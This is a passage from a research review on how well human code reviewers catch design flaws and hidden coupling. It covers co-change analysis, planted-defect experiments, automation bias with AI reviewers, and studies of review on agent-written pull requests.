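A structural dependency is an explicit link in the code, such as an import or a function call. These links can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each file to every file it uses. Two files have hidden coupling if changing one can require changing the other, even though no chain of arrows leads from either file to the other. The checkout code and the tax job have hidden coupling. The files in the cycle don't, because each link between them is an explicit import, even though a reviewer sees only one of those links.

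Version history can expose hidden coupling through co-change, which Gall and colleagues called logical coupling and other researchers call evolutionary coupling. Zimmermann and colleagues measured it with two quantities, which *Gain-loss ratio of storing intermediate data from workflows* (2022) sets out:

- support(A, B) = number of commits that changed both A and B
- confidence(A ⇒ B) = support(A, B) ÷ number of commits that changed A

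Suppose developers have changed the checkout file in 20 commits and the tax job in 5, and 4 of these commits changed both. The support is 4. The confidence that a change to the tax job comes with a change to checkout is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. In the other direction it is only 4 ÷ 20, or 20%, because most changes to checkout have nothing to do with tax. The gift-card change needs a warning in this weaker direction, so a tool that warned only above 50% would miss it. Support matters too, because two files that each changed once, in the same commit, have a confidence of 100% based on only that commit.

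ROSE, an early tool described in *GitCF* (2026), uses rules about which parts of the code tend to change together to suggest other places that a developer may need to edit. Later tools also connect A and C if A tends to change with B, and B with C. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) counts joint changes by pull request, because a pull request groups related edits that a developer may have spread over several commits.

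Change history can reveal connections between methods that the code's structure doesn't show. *Enhancing Software Maintenance* (2024), which presents a co-change tool called CoRanker, includes a manual check of 20 top-ranked pairs of methods. Twelve pairs were in the same class and three had a direct call between them. The other five had no explicit dependency but carried out closely related functions. Twenty pairs are too few to estimate how common such links are.

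Besides needing a long history, co-change is a poor detector of hidden coupling because it mostly finds links that somebody already knew about. If every developer who changed checkout forgot the tax job, the two files would have no joint edits and a support of zero. Co-change also produces false alarms, for example when one commit reformats hundreds of unrelated files.

### Change impact analysis

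Change impact analysis estimates which other parts of a program a change may affect. One method follows structural dependencies from the changed function back to everything that uses it. Another runs the program, often through its tests, and records which functions depend on each other in practice. A third uses co-change, meaning which parts of the program have been changed together in the past. According to *Evaluating Heuristics for Iterative Impact Analysis* (2019), co-change can uncover relations that program analysis can't detect.

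The structural method works well for the third pull request. It starts from the notifications module and finds that orders uses it, then that billing uses orders. For the fourth, it finds the code that calls checkout, but the nightly tax job doesn't call checkout. Running the program would reveal the link only if the same run included both a checkout and the tax job, and the tool tracked data through the database.

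*Caprese* (2026) describes a tool that combines history with information from running the program. It takes the functions that a developer has modified and returns a ranked list of others to inspect. Its measure of confidence extends the earlier one to groups of functions:

confidence(P) = support(P) ÷ support(P_c)

Here P is a set of functions that have changed together in the past, and P_c is the part of that set that the current change modifies. Suppose a pull request modifies functions a and b. If 10 past commits changed both a and b, and 7 of those also changed c, then c has a confidence of 70%. This can find a link that comparing functions in pairs would miss. If a changes very often, the confidence for c based on a alone may be low, but a and b changing together is a much more specific sign that c needs attention.

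### How many planted defects reviewers find

In the examples so far, the reviewer lacks the evidence needed to spot the flaw. In experiments with planted defects, reviewers also miss many even when the evidence is in the diff.

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, review one small and two large changes to the text editor jEdit. Some defects were "delocalized", meaning that a reader can find them only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. In one example, a method takes a column's old position followed by its new one, but a call elsewhere in the change passes the two in the wrong order.

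In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (2022), Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues reused the three changes with 67 developers from an outsourcing company. Most were novice reviewers, and 39 had already worked more than eight hours that day.

| Change | Files | Lines shown | Defects | Found (Baum and colleagues) | Delocalized defects found (Baum and colleagues) | Found (Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues) |
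|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 31 | 3 | 59% | 76% of 1 | 12.5% |
| Large A | 7 | 490 | 9 | 35% | 35% of 2 | 7.5% |
| Large B | 7 | 233 | 10 | 35% | 21% of 3 | 2.4% |

The developers tested by Baum and colleagues found the delocalized defect in the small change more often than the two local ones, which they found about 50% of the time. So connecting two pieces of code isn't always hard when both are on the screen and there is little else to read. The delocalized defects in large change A were also swapped arguments, but reviewers caught them only about half as often. The small change always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the drop. But the drop was about as large in the first large review as in the second, which suggests that tiredness wasn't the main cause.

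Baum and colleagues also tested working memory by asking participants to remember letters while solving arithmetic problems. People with higher scores found more delocalized defects (a rank correlation of 0.24, on a scale from −1 to 1), but the correlation for other defects was near zero. This fits the idea that a reviewer has to remember one part of the code while reading another. Time spent on the review was more strongly associated with finding defects than working memory was.

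None of these defects was a design-level flaw. Participants in both experiments were asked to find only errors in what the program does, and Baum and colleagues left out maintainability because people agree less on what counts as a maintainability defect. Participants couldn't open the rest of the codebase, but they didn't need it to find the defects. The swapped arguments are the closest to the tax problem because the evidence is in two places, but both were in the diff. If reviewers miss most such defects in a large change, they will presumably do worse when one of the places is missing from the diff.

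Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues tested whether guidance helps reviewers find defects. One group reviewed as they liked, a second had an 18-item checklist with at least one item related to each defect, and a third was guided through the same items class by class and method by method. Across all three changes, the unguided group found 7.0% of the defects, the checklist group 9.7% and the guided checklist group 7.3%. The guided checklist did best on the small change, at 20.0% compared with 7.4% for the unguided group, and the plain checklist did best on large change B. Rates this low are weak evidence of how much either checklist would help experienced reviewers. A checklist also can't supply missing evidence, though an item such as "check who else reads this column" might prompt someone to search for the tax job. Neither experiment tested anything like this.

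### File order and reading strategy

A file's position can also affect whether reviewers find a defect in it. For *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 106 participants a change to five short files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. One defect was an unhandled case in a discount rule, and the other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program run one instruction too many. About half the participants saw those two files swapped.

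Reviewers found the discount defect 61% of the time when its file came first (34 of 56) and 36% when it came last (18 of 50). The paper reports this as 64% lower odds, where odds are the number who found the defect divided by the number who didn't (34 ÷ 22 = 1.55 for first, 18 ÷ 32 = 0.56 for last). Reviewers found the missing "break" 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be chance. Most participants thought the file's position had not affected them.

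Both defects were line-level bugs. Fregnan and colleagues also avoided links between files that weren't next to each other, to isolate the effect of file position. This makes sense for their question, but it removes the kind of connection that makes design flaws hard to see.

On real projects, the relation between file order and later bugs looks much weaker. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects in *Does Order Matter?*. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request that changed it included a bug fix to that file. The share of files with a missed bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in 30th. Because this measure counts more than half of all files as buggy, it probably includes many fixes unrelated to the earlier change. It also can't separate design flaws from other problems.

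Their result on attention is easier to interpret. Each extra file in a pull request reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. If that holds across sizes, going from 5 files to 20 multiplies the odds by 0.913¹⁵, or about 0.26. Large pull requests are therefore a problem whether or not reviewers approve them superficially.

*Test-Driven Code Review*, by Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), is the only one of these reading experiments that planted maintainability issues as well as bugs. Ninety-two participants reviewed one or two changes to a version of the game Pac-Man. One change contained four bugs and two maintainability issues, and the other contained five bugs and three maintainability issues. Participants saw either the tests first, the production code (the program itself) first, or only the production code.

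| Order | Bugs found in production code | Maintainability issues found in production code | Bugs found in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first | 28% | 8% | 40% |
| Production code first | 33% | 21% | 17% |
| Production code only | 28% | 18% | not shown |

Reviewers who read the tests first found more bugs in the tests but fewer maintainability issues in the production code. Both differences were statistically significant. Reviewers seem to have limited attention, so a strategy that directs it to one kind of problem can take it away from another.

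The maintainability issues included misleading names, incorrect documentation and a function that did more than it should. These are evolvability defects, which make code harder to understand or modify but don't change the program's behavior. They are closer to design flaws than a missing "break" is, but a reader can recognize each one from a single place in the code. Reviewers in every group still found a smaller share of these issues than of the bugs in the same code.

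### Showing reviewers the connections

If reviewers miss design flaws because they can't see the connections, a tool that shows them should help, and developers seem to want one. Rahman and colleagues summarize an earlier survey of 1,355 developers in which only 10.2% considered alphabetical order the best way to present files, and 66% of reviewers asked for grouping by dependency and an order they could customize.

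Baum and colleagues tested something similar in the experiment on working memory. They arranged the parts of each large change so that related code, such as a method and the calls to it, was either close together or scattered. Among the 18 people in the comparison of the best and worst orders that kept each file whole, the median was 8.7 defects an hour with the better order and 5.5 with the worse one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11). A second comparison, in which the order could split files, gave a higher median for the better order but a slightly lower mean. The experiment had fewer participants than planned, so a useful effect could have gone undetected.

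Better ordering can only rearrange what is already in the diff, so it wouldn't show reviewers the other two imports in the cycle or the tax job. No experiment seems to have given reviewers a dependency map or a list of affected files and then counted the design flaws they caught. Developers of impact-analysis tools typically score them by how well the suggestions match past edits. A good score means the right file is on the list, but a reviewer still has to open it and understand why it matters.

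A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant the third and fourth pull requests in a real codebase, give every reviewer access to all the files, and show half of them a list of affected files. The list would have to include some irrelevant files, as it would in practice, so that it didn't give away the answer.

### Automation bias

When an AI system has already reviewed a change, its comments also affect where people look. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of searching carefully oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, follows Mosier and colleagues in dividing the resulting errors into two kinds. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission when they follow the system's advice even though it is wrong.

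Suppose an AI reviewer comments on the negative amount in the gift-card change but doesn't mention the tax job. A person who assumes the review lists every problem and approves the corrected code makes an error of omission. If the AI reviewer also recommends copying the tax rule into the checkout file and the person agrees, they make an error of commission, and the shop has another copy of the rule to maintain.

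Diomidis Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), gives a reason to expect both errors with AI-written code. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand usually has to understand it first, or the change won't work. Someone who reviews an AI's change after it has passed the tests faces no such check, and can approve it while wrongly believing they understand it. Spinellis connects this to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they could explain how something works. The original experiments used objects such as sewing machines and can openers. People plausibly overestimate their grasp of a software design too, but Spinellis offers no measurements of reviewers.

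Most of the measurements come from medicine and aviation. In an experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, people missed prescribing errors that the software didn't flag and acted on incorrect alerts. In a study cited by *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and at the end of a shift. The effect is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

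Conditions in code review are very similar. A busy developer may get mostly accurate comments from an AI reviewer, and a review with no comments is much like a "normal" result. The tendency therefore probably carries over, but there is little reason to expect the same error rates. A clinician who doubts an alert can usually check it against the prescription or scan, whereas a code reviewer who doubts an AI review that reports no design problems may not know which files to open, and colleagues may disagree about whether the design is bad. Reviewers could therefore still miss the tax job even without automation bias.

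Some of the medical evidence is also encouraging. In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts greatly reduced errors. An AI reviewer that searched the whole codebase and pointed to the tax job could help in the same way.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on code directly. Twenty-nine developers did 72 reviews of small programs with 48 planted issues in total. They started some reviews from nothing, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a list of every planted issue, which the researchers presented as AI-generated.

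Participants in the study by Tufano and colleagues kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 had raised. Many of those issues may have been real, so this doesn't in itself show that participants accepted false ones. But those who started from an AI review mostly looked at the places it had pointed to, while those who started without one commented on a much wider range of places. With GPT-4's help, participants found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones, and they didn't save time. The researchers don't report a significant fall in high-severity issues either, so the narrower search didn't clearly make the reviews worse.

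The planted issues included duplicated code and overly long methods, the closest any of these experiments came to design-level flaws. But the longest program had 528 lines, so a reviewer could read all of it, and nothing depended on a file they hadn't seen. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. Even so, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that AI reviews redirect people's attention.

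Existing comments don't always narrow what reviewers look for. Fregnan and colleagues describe another experiment, by Spadini and colleagues, in which reviewers saw a comment about one bug before they began. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the comment didn't lead them to overlook other kinds of bug. A complete AI review may have a stronger effect than a single comment because it looks like finished work.

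## What reviewers find in code written by people

The experiments with planted defects used small changes and mostly line-level bugs. Researchers have also studied reviews on real projects, where reviewers often know the system, can open any file and may have to maintain the code. These reviews predate coding agents, so they show what people find in code that other people wrote.

### What the 75% figure covers

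*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) covers nine reviews at a software company and 23 by university students. The company made engineering design software, and each of its three products had more than a million lines of code and was 8 to 15 years old. The company kept no detailed records of what reviews found, so Mäntylä sat in on the review meetings and recorded them. Before each meeting, one to four reviewers, mostly from the programmer's own team, had read all the new and changed lines. The students reviewed Java classes that averaged 188 lines. In both settings, the programmers had tested their code before the review, which would have removed some of the bugs.

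Mäntylä and Lassenius counted an issue as a defect if the review team agreed that it fell short on quality. They called a defect functional if it might make the system fail when it runs, and classed all others, including breaches of coding standards, as evolvability defects. When unsure, they counted the defect as functional.

Of the 388 findings from the company's reviews, 71% were evolvability defects, 21% were functional defects, and the rest were false alarms. The students' reviews produced 371 findings, of which 77% were evolvability defects, 13% were functional defects, and the rest were false alarms. These results confirmed Siy and Votta's earlier proposal, based on data from a single company, that about three quarters of the defects reviewers find concern maintainability.

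It would be easy to read this as evidence that review is mostly about design, but the category is much broader than that. Mäntylä (2009), in *Software Evolvability*, a doctoral dissertation, gives the detailed counts:

| Kind of evolvability defect | Company | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation: names, comments, declarations | 96 (35%) | 132 (46%) |
| Layout: indentation, blank lines, brackets | 27 (10%) | 31 (11%) |
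| Organisation: code to move, split or remove | 73 (26%) | 85 (30%) |
| Solution approach: code to write in a different way | 80 (29%) | 39 (14%) |

Documentation and layout account for 45% of the company's evolvability defects and 57% of the students'. The other two groups, organisation and solution approach, also contain many small defects. The company's 73 organisation defects include 21 pieces of dead code, which the program never uses, and 9 overlong routines. Of the 80 solution-approach defects, 25 are calls that should have gone to a different function, and 16 are failures to use a standard method, such as a named constant instead of a bare number.

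The clearest design findings are 17 cases of functionality in the wrong place and 6 cases where the system needed something new, such as an extra class. These make up 23 of the 359 genuine defects reviewers found at the company, or 6%. A broader count would add 19 cases of duplication and 16 defects from the two groups labelled "others", which included wrong couplings between parts of the system and too many different ways of handling errors. That brings the total to 58, or 16%. The 75% figure is compatible with a design share anywhere in this range.

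Some of the company's functional defects also went beyond a few lines. Unlike the students, the company's reviewers found incomplete features that wouldn't work in every situation, and defects in parts of the application that weren't under review.

### Later studies in open source and at Microsoft

A review comment doesn't always lead to a change, so Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, compared the code submitted for review with the code finally accepted. Among more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code, they found only two that consistently reviewed every change: ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates molecules.

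Beller and colleagues classified 1,469 changes that developers made during review. Evolvability changes made up 81% and 75% of two samples from ConQAT and 69% of the sample from GROMACS. The similarity to the earlier figures is fairly striking, because the two projects differed in programming language, team and review process. But the largest category was again code comments, at about 20% of changes, followed by names of variables and other elements, at about 10%.

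Code authors acted on more than 90% of review comments in ConQAT and 65% in GROMACS. They made 10% to 22% of the changes without a written request, so a count of comments would miss these changes. ConQAT's developers said the unrequested changes were almost always improvements that authors decided to make themselves during the review.

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) also found a gap at Microsoft between what developers expect from review and what they get. The study drew on interviews, surveys and hundreds of classified review comments from a range of teams. Finding defects was still the main reason people gave for reviewing code, but reviews were less about defects than they expected and did more to spread knowledge and keep the team aware of changes. This could help with design indirectly, because a developer who learns from one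 review that the shop's tax job reads the amount_due column is more likely to object when a later change alters what that column means.

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a short 2015 talk paper from Microsoft by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, reports that only about 15% of review comments point to a possible defect, while at least 50% concern long-term maintainability. The paper doesn't describe the sample or how the comments were classified, so the 15% deserves less weight than the counts from the other studies. The title also claims more than the 15% supports, because if reviewers write a lot of comments, 15% of them could still cover most of the bugs.

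They also found that the code's authors considered only 33% of comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code before, but about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. Familiarity presumably matters even more for catching design flaws, because a reviewer can spot a reversed comparison without knowing the rest of the system, but can't tell that a function belongs in another module without knowing what the other modules do.

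### Structural problems that reviewers notice

Reviewers see more than surface matters such as names, comments and stray lines, though these counts might suggest otherwise. The evidence comes from reviews in OpenStack, an open-source platform for cloud computing. In *Symptoms of Architecture Erosion in Code Reviews*, Li, Soliman and colleagues (2022) studied comments from 2014 to 2018 on two OpenStack projects, Nova, which manages virtual servers, and Neutron, which handles networking. They looked for signs of architecture erosion, the gradual divergence of a system from its intended design.

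Li and colleagues searched 309,311 comments for words such as "layer", "violate", "cyclic" and "redundant", and read the 20,211 comments that matched. They also read 1,063 random comments that contained none of the words. In total they found 502 comments about erosion, in 472 discussion threads.

Breaches of the intended architecture came up in 75 threads, functionality that duplicated another component's in 73, circular dependencies in 56, obsolete functionality in 39, and components with too many responsibilities in 26. To spot several of these problems, a reviewer has to know things that the diff doesn't show. A reviewer who wrote "this is duplicated in the other module" had to know what was in that module, and recognising a breach of layering requires knowing what the layers are. So reviewers can notice duplicated functionality, dependency cycles and broken architectural rules, at least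 on projects whose intended design they know.

Hidden coupling is much rarer in these comments. The nearest categories are implicit dependency, which is counted together with four other kinds of dependency problem in a group of 11 threads, and logical coupling, which is counted together with seven other kinds of interface problem in a group of 37. So at most 48 of the 472 threads, or 10%, were about hidden coupling, and the real number is probably much lower. The search could be part of the reason, since Li and colleagues didn't include "coupling" or "implicit" among their keywords.

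They put the proportion of comments about erosion at 2.4%, but that is a share of the comments they read, and most of those already contained a keyword. The random sample gives a rough way to estimate the share among all comments:

- comments about erosion in the random sample: 7 ÷ 1,063 = 0.66%
- expected among the 289,100 comments without a keyword: 0.66% × 289,100 ≈ 1,900
- with the 495 that the keywords found: about 2,400, or 0.8% of all comments

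Because the sample contained only seven such comments, the total could plausibly be from about 1,300 to 4,400. Even at the low end, the keyword search would have missed more than half of the comments about erosion. If the total were 2,400, there would be about one erosion comment for every 16 code changes in the two projects. That is rare compared with other kinds of comment, but it may not be rare compared with the number of design flaws in 16 changes.

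When reviewers did raise an erosion problem, developers usually dealt with it. The projects merged 361 of the 472 changes, and developers fixed the problem first in 312 of those (86%). The other 49 were merged without a fix or a reply to the comment. Li and colleagues report a higher figure, 90% addressed, because they also count 111 changes that developers abandoned. But 79 of those had failed automatic tests, so developers may have abandoned them for reasons unrelated to the erosion comment.

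Design objections probably do stop some changes, though. ElZanaty (2019) found that developers abandoned changes significantly more often when they had received design feedback. Reviewers also suggested a solution in 73% of the design comments.

Li, Liang and Avgeriou (2023), in *Warnings*, added two projects from Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces, and looked only at architecture violations. They found 606 comments, of which 205 concerned inconsistencies between parts of the structure, 92 earlier design decisions, and 91 general design principles. In one comment, a developer explained avoiding an import from Nova: "the intent is for this file to eventually not use anything in nova". The import would have been one ordinary line in the diff, wrong only because of a plan for the file's future.

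Not all 606 comments are about design-level flaws. One example under "database design" is a randomly generated number that matched one already in the database, which sounds much more like an ordinary bug. The comments are still good evidence that some reviewers think about a system's intended structure, though they can't show how often reviewers should have raised a problem and didn't.

### How often architectural changes get discussed

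To find architectural changes that reviewers overlooked, researchers need a way to detect them even when nobody mentions them. Paixao, Krinke and colleagues (2017), in *Are Developers Aware of the Architectural Impact of Their Changes?*, used two measures of structure. Cohesion is how closely a module's contents belong together, and coupling is how much modules depend on each other. For example, a change that makes the shop's billing module call ten functions in the orders module would raise coupling.

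Paixao and colleagues computed both measures before and after 8,900 reviewed changes in four open-source systems. The measures moved in 2,152 cases, significantly in 338 of them. They read those 338 reviews and found that developers had discussed the effect on the structure in 38%.

*The Impact of Code Review on Architectural Changes* (Paixao, Krinke and colleagues, 2021), a larger version of the study, covered 18,400 reviews across seven systems. It found 731 changes that significantly affected the architecture, and developers discussed that effect in 31% of them. The other 500 or so went through review with no recorded discussion of their effect on the architecture.

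The 31% figure is the closest these studies come to a human detection rate for design flaws, but it isn't a true detection rate. Many of the 731 changes may have improved the structure, leaving reviewers no flaw to report. Developers may also have settled the design elsewhere, such as on a mailing list, before the review began. Both are reasons to think 31% is too pessimistic.

The 38% figure may also be too optimistic. In the 2017 study, developers tended to be more aware of a change's architectural effect when it improved the structure. If 38% is the average over changes that helped and changes that did harm, discussion must be less common than that for the harmful ones, where a reviewer would be most useful. This makes sense, since someone who sets out to clean up a module will usually say so in the description, whereas someone who tangles two modules together while adding a feature may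 not know they have done it.

When reviewers did give architectural feedback, developers addressed it in 73% of cases. When a review included discussion of structure, the merged version of the change also tended to improve the architecture more. Some of this may be because developers who care about structure both discuss it more and write better changes. But developers acted on most of the feedback, which suggests that the discussion itself helped too.

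Like the smell detectors, these measures miss hidden coupling. They wouldn't have counted the gift-card change to the shop as an architectural change, so it couldn't have lowered the 31%.

### Design quality after review

If reviewers caught most design problems, code should rarely leave review with a worse design than it entered with. *How Does Modern Code Review Impact Software Design Degradation?* (Uchôa, Barbosa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 14,971 merged reviews from the same seven systems. A tool checked for 27 symptoms of poor design before and after each revision of a change. Seventeen were coarse-grained, such as cyclic dependencies or a class with too many responsibilities, and ten were fine-grained, such as long methods or unexplained numbers in the code.

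Most reviews made little or no difference to the number of symptoms, which isn't surprising, since many changes don't touch the design. It is more worrying that developers often added and removed symptoms between revisions within a review, frequently with a net increase, even when someone had raised an explicit concern about design. Reviews with such a concern usually left the design better or unchanged, but discussing the design didn't reliably prevent it from getting worse.

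Uchôa and colleagues describe one review in jgit, a Java version of the version-control system Git. The change went through 22 revisions, and most of the discussion was about functional requirements, side effects and tests. Nobody commented on the structure until 16 revisions in, when a reviewer objected to a true-or-false parameter in one method. The author disagreed, and the reviewer did not insist. During the review, the number of symptoms of design degradation in the two main classes rose from 60 to 73.

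The new symptoms in this case included unexplained numbers and an empty block where the code should have handled an error. The reviewers missed them even though a reader can see both in a few lines. They seem to have focused on whether the change worked. Similarly, in the experiment by Spadini and colleagues, reviewers who read tests first found fewer maintainability issues.

Long discussions and frequent disagreement were both associated with more degradation. Difficult changes probably cause longer arguments and also leave more symptoms of degradation, whatever the reviewers do, so this correlation doesn't mean that teams should argue less.

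A follow-up to this work, *Predicting Design Impactful Changes in Modern Code Review* (2021), adds that symptoms of degradation often lead reviewers to reject a change. This is further evidence that reviewers respond to structural problems, or at least to things that accompany them. But the paper concludes that review practices alone aren't enough to prevent design decay.

*Do Code Review Practices Impact Design Quality?* (Morales and colleagues, 2015) compared components within Qt and within two imaging toolkits, VTK and ITK. The study covered seven anti-patterns, which are common but poor solutions to design problems. According to Uchôa and colleagues' summary, components with limited review coverage (the share of changes that get a review) and little reviewer participation were more prone to anti-patterns than components with more active review.

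This result and the finding about long discussions can both be true, because the two studies compare different things. A component can get regular attention from several reviewers without any of its changes causing a long argument. The result from Morales and colleagues is also a correlation, and a team that looks after a component well may both review it more and design it better. Even if review does reduce anti-patterns, reviewers may not have recognised them. A reviewer who asks for a simpler method because they can't follow it may get a structural problem removed without thinking of it as one.

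### Why comment counts can't give a detection rate

In the study by Mäntylä and Lassenius, company reviewers found 17 cases of misplaced functionality and 6 where the system needed something new. Students found 4 cases of misplaced functionality and none where something new was needed. The students probably had fewer design flaws to find, because the company's code was far larger and more complex, and the course staff had given the students a design to work from. Mäntylä and Lassenius also attribute the difference to the software rather than to the reviewers' skill.

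The same problem affects comparisons over time. In Nova and Neutron, comments about erosion fell between 2014 and 2018, both in number and as a share of all comments. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the architecture was stabilizing. It could equally mean that reviewers had got used to the flaws, or that the people who knew the intended design had moved on. We can't tell which explanation is right from the comments alone, but a separate measure of the architecture over those years would help.

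Judging reviewers by their comments can also underrate them. The company held design reviews before anyone wrote the code, so flaws caught there would never have reached the code review. Mäntylä and Lassenius had no data on what the design reviews found. Programmers may also structure their code more carefully when they know a colleague will read it, which would prevent flaws without producing any comments.

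A count of the flaws present would solve these problems, but people don't agree well on what to count. In experiments for his dissertation, Mäntylä asked students to judge the same pieces of code and measured their agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Agreement was 0.78 on whether a method was too long and 0.82 on whether it took too many parameters. Agreement on whether the code needed restructuring at all was 0.35 in one experiment and 0.40 in another. It was lowest, at 0.24, for the judgement closest to design, which was whether code showed "feature envy", where a method mostly uses another class's data and may belong there instead. Professional developers who know the system might agree more than students.

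## How people review code written by agents

In the survey that Newman and colleagues ran in July and August 2026, most developers said that their reviewing had shifted toward design and intent. Some interviewees put this down to AI tools that clear up small errors before a person looks at the code. But other answers describe conditions that make design flaws harder to catch:

| What reviewers experience | At least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
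|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The code reimplemented something that already existed | 27% | 39% | 26% |
| The code broke architectural or stylistic conventions | 33% | 33% | 34% |

The increases in the first three rows are statistically significant. The increase in reimplemented code is borderline (p = 0.09), and broken conventions did not change significantly.

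Design flaws are especially hard to catch in larger changes. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers could usually connect two pieces of code in a small change but usually failed to in a large one.

Asking about a design decision doesn't help much when the author can't justify the change. One interviewee asked authors about their choices and was told "AI just did this and I left it like that". Another now reviews every pull request as closely as an intern's, because an author's good record no longer shows how carefully anyone has thought about the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found a similar concern. Respondents didn't reject AI-written pull requests on principle, but they wanted a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project and a person who would take responsibility for the code after the merge.

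Review is also more often the first time that anyone besides the author looks at the design. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 44% of respondents agreed that authors now discuss design with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed. The paper's main text gives 56% and 15%, but those figures belong to a different question, about the effort of verifying that a pull request addresses the right problem. Interviewees said that agents make prototypes easy to build, so people try a design out instead of discussing it first. By the time a reviewer sees the design, someone has already built it and it probably works, which presumably makes it harder to object.

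The last row of the table may be good news, and it fits Ghimire and Damian's finding that agents rarely break written rules about dependencies. But the question combines architecture with style, so an improvement in formatting could hide a decline in structure. The question also covers only the breaches that reviewers noticed. If nearly half of reviewers now review less thoroughly, they could notice the same number of breaches while missing more.

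Some interviews suggest that flaws get through review. An agent's change to a mail product fixed one problem but introduced another that affected how everyone viewed their mail, and the team realised this only after merging the code. Another team had several interdependent pull requests open at once, so nobody could know what merging any of them would do. The imaginary shop had the same problem with its three imports.

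The survey measures what developers at one company say they do and notice, and about 9% of those invited gave usable answers. Nobody counted the flaws in the code they had reviewed, so we can't tell from their answers whether their extra attention to design has helped them detect flaws.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Many pull requests by agents on GitHub get no visible review from a person. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied this in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, using AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. They first looked at all 33,596 pull requests by agents in projects with at least 100 stars, then compared pull requests by agents and by people within the projects that had both.

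| | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, shared projects | People's pull requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed only by people | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Reviewed by both | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests, almost the same as the 30.8% for people's. The figure for agents across all projects is 15.9%, but it isn't comparable with the 30.8% because it covers a different set of projects.

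People are involved in agents' pull requests about as often as in other people's, but they seem to write less about the code itself. In the shared projects, 25.9% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. Without these instructions and commands to other automated tools, each agent's pull request with human participation received about 1.4 comments from people, compared with 2.4 for each pull request by a person. Agents' pull requests may also have been smaller or simpler, which Duma and colleagues didn't control for.

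People were also much less likely to be the only reviewers. When an AI reviewer has already commented, automation bias may lead a person to look in fewer places.

These figures leave out some human oversight, because a maintainer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting. They also don't show what share of comments concern design, because all human comments except instructions to tools fall into one category, which includes both detailed criticism and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Duma and colleagues tried to separate the two but couldn't do so reliably.

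### How many comments concern design

Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, come closest to measuring what share of review comments concern design. Two of them sorted 340 human comments on merged agent pull requests by hand, half from core developers (a project's most active contributors) and half from less active ones. Most comments concerned evolvability, at 52.8% for core developers and 59.3% for the others. Of the core developers' comments, 18.2% suggested another way to solve the problem. Of the less active developers' comments, 17.6% concerned how the code was organised.

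Mäntylä and Lassenius found roughly the same at a software company long before coding agents, where 22% of genuine defects concerned the solution approach and 20% the organisation of the code. In both studies, these categories include small matters. For example, a reviewer asks the agent in a "solution approach" comment to call GetIncludedPlatforms instead of GetAllPlatforms throughout a file, and another comment, under "organisation", is a request to combine two sections of a document. Design-level flaws must therefore account for a smaller share than these figures suggest, though the published categories don't show how much smaller. High-level design discussion has a separate category, within a group that also includes ordinary questions. The whole group made up about 14% of comments.

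The sample also includes only merged pull requests, so it misses any design objection that kept a change from being merged. Of the 6,819 merged pull requests that Cynthia and colleagues started with, only 1,501 (22%) had any review comments to sample.

Developers sometimes repair the structure of an agent's code without commenting on it, so a count of review comments would miss this work. Core developers added their own commits to 28.3% of the agent pull requests they accepted, and less active developers to 23.5%. Both groups often did this to refactor. In one project, an agent moved files, reorganised components and cleaned up shared code, but the result failed the automatic checks. A core developer then made 19 further commits, adding 1,154 lines and deleting 1,126, and undid one of the agent's commits.

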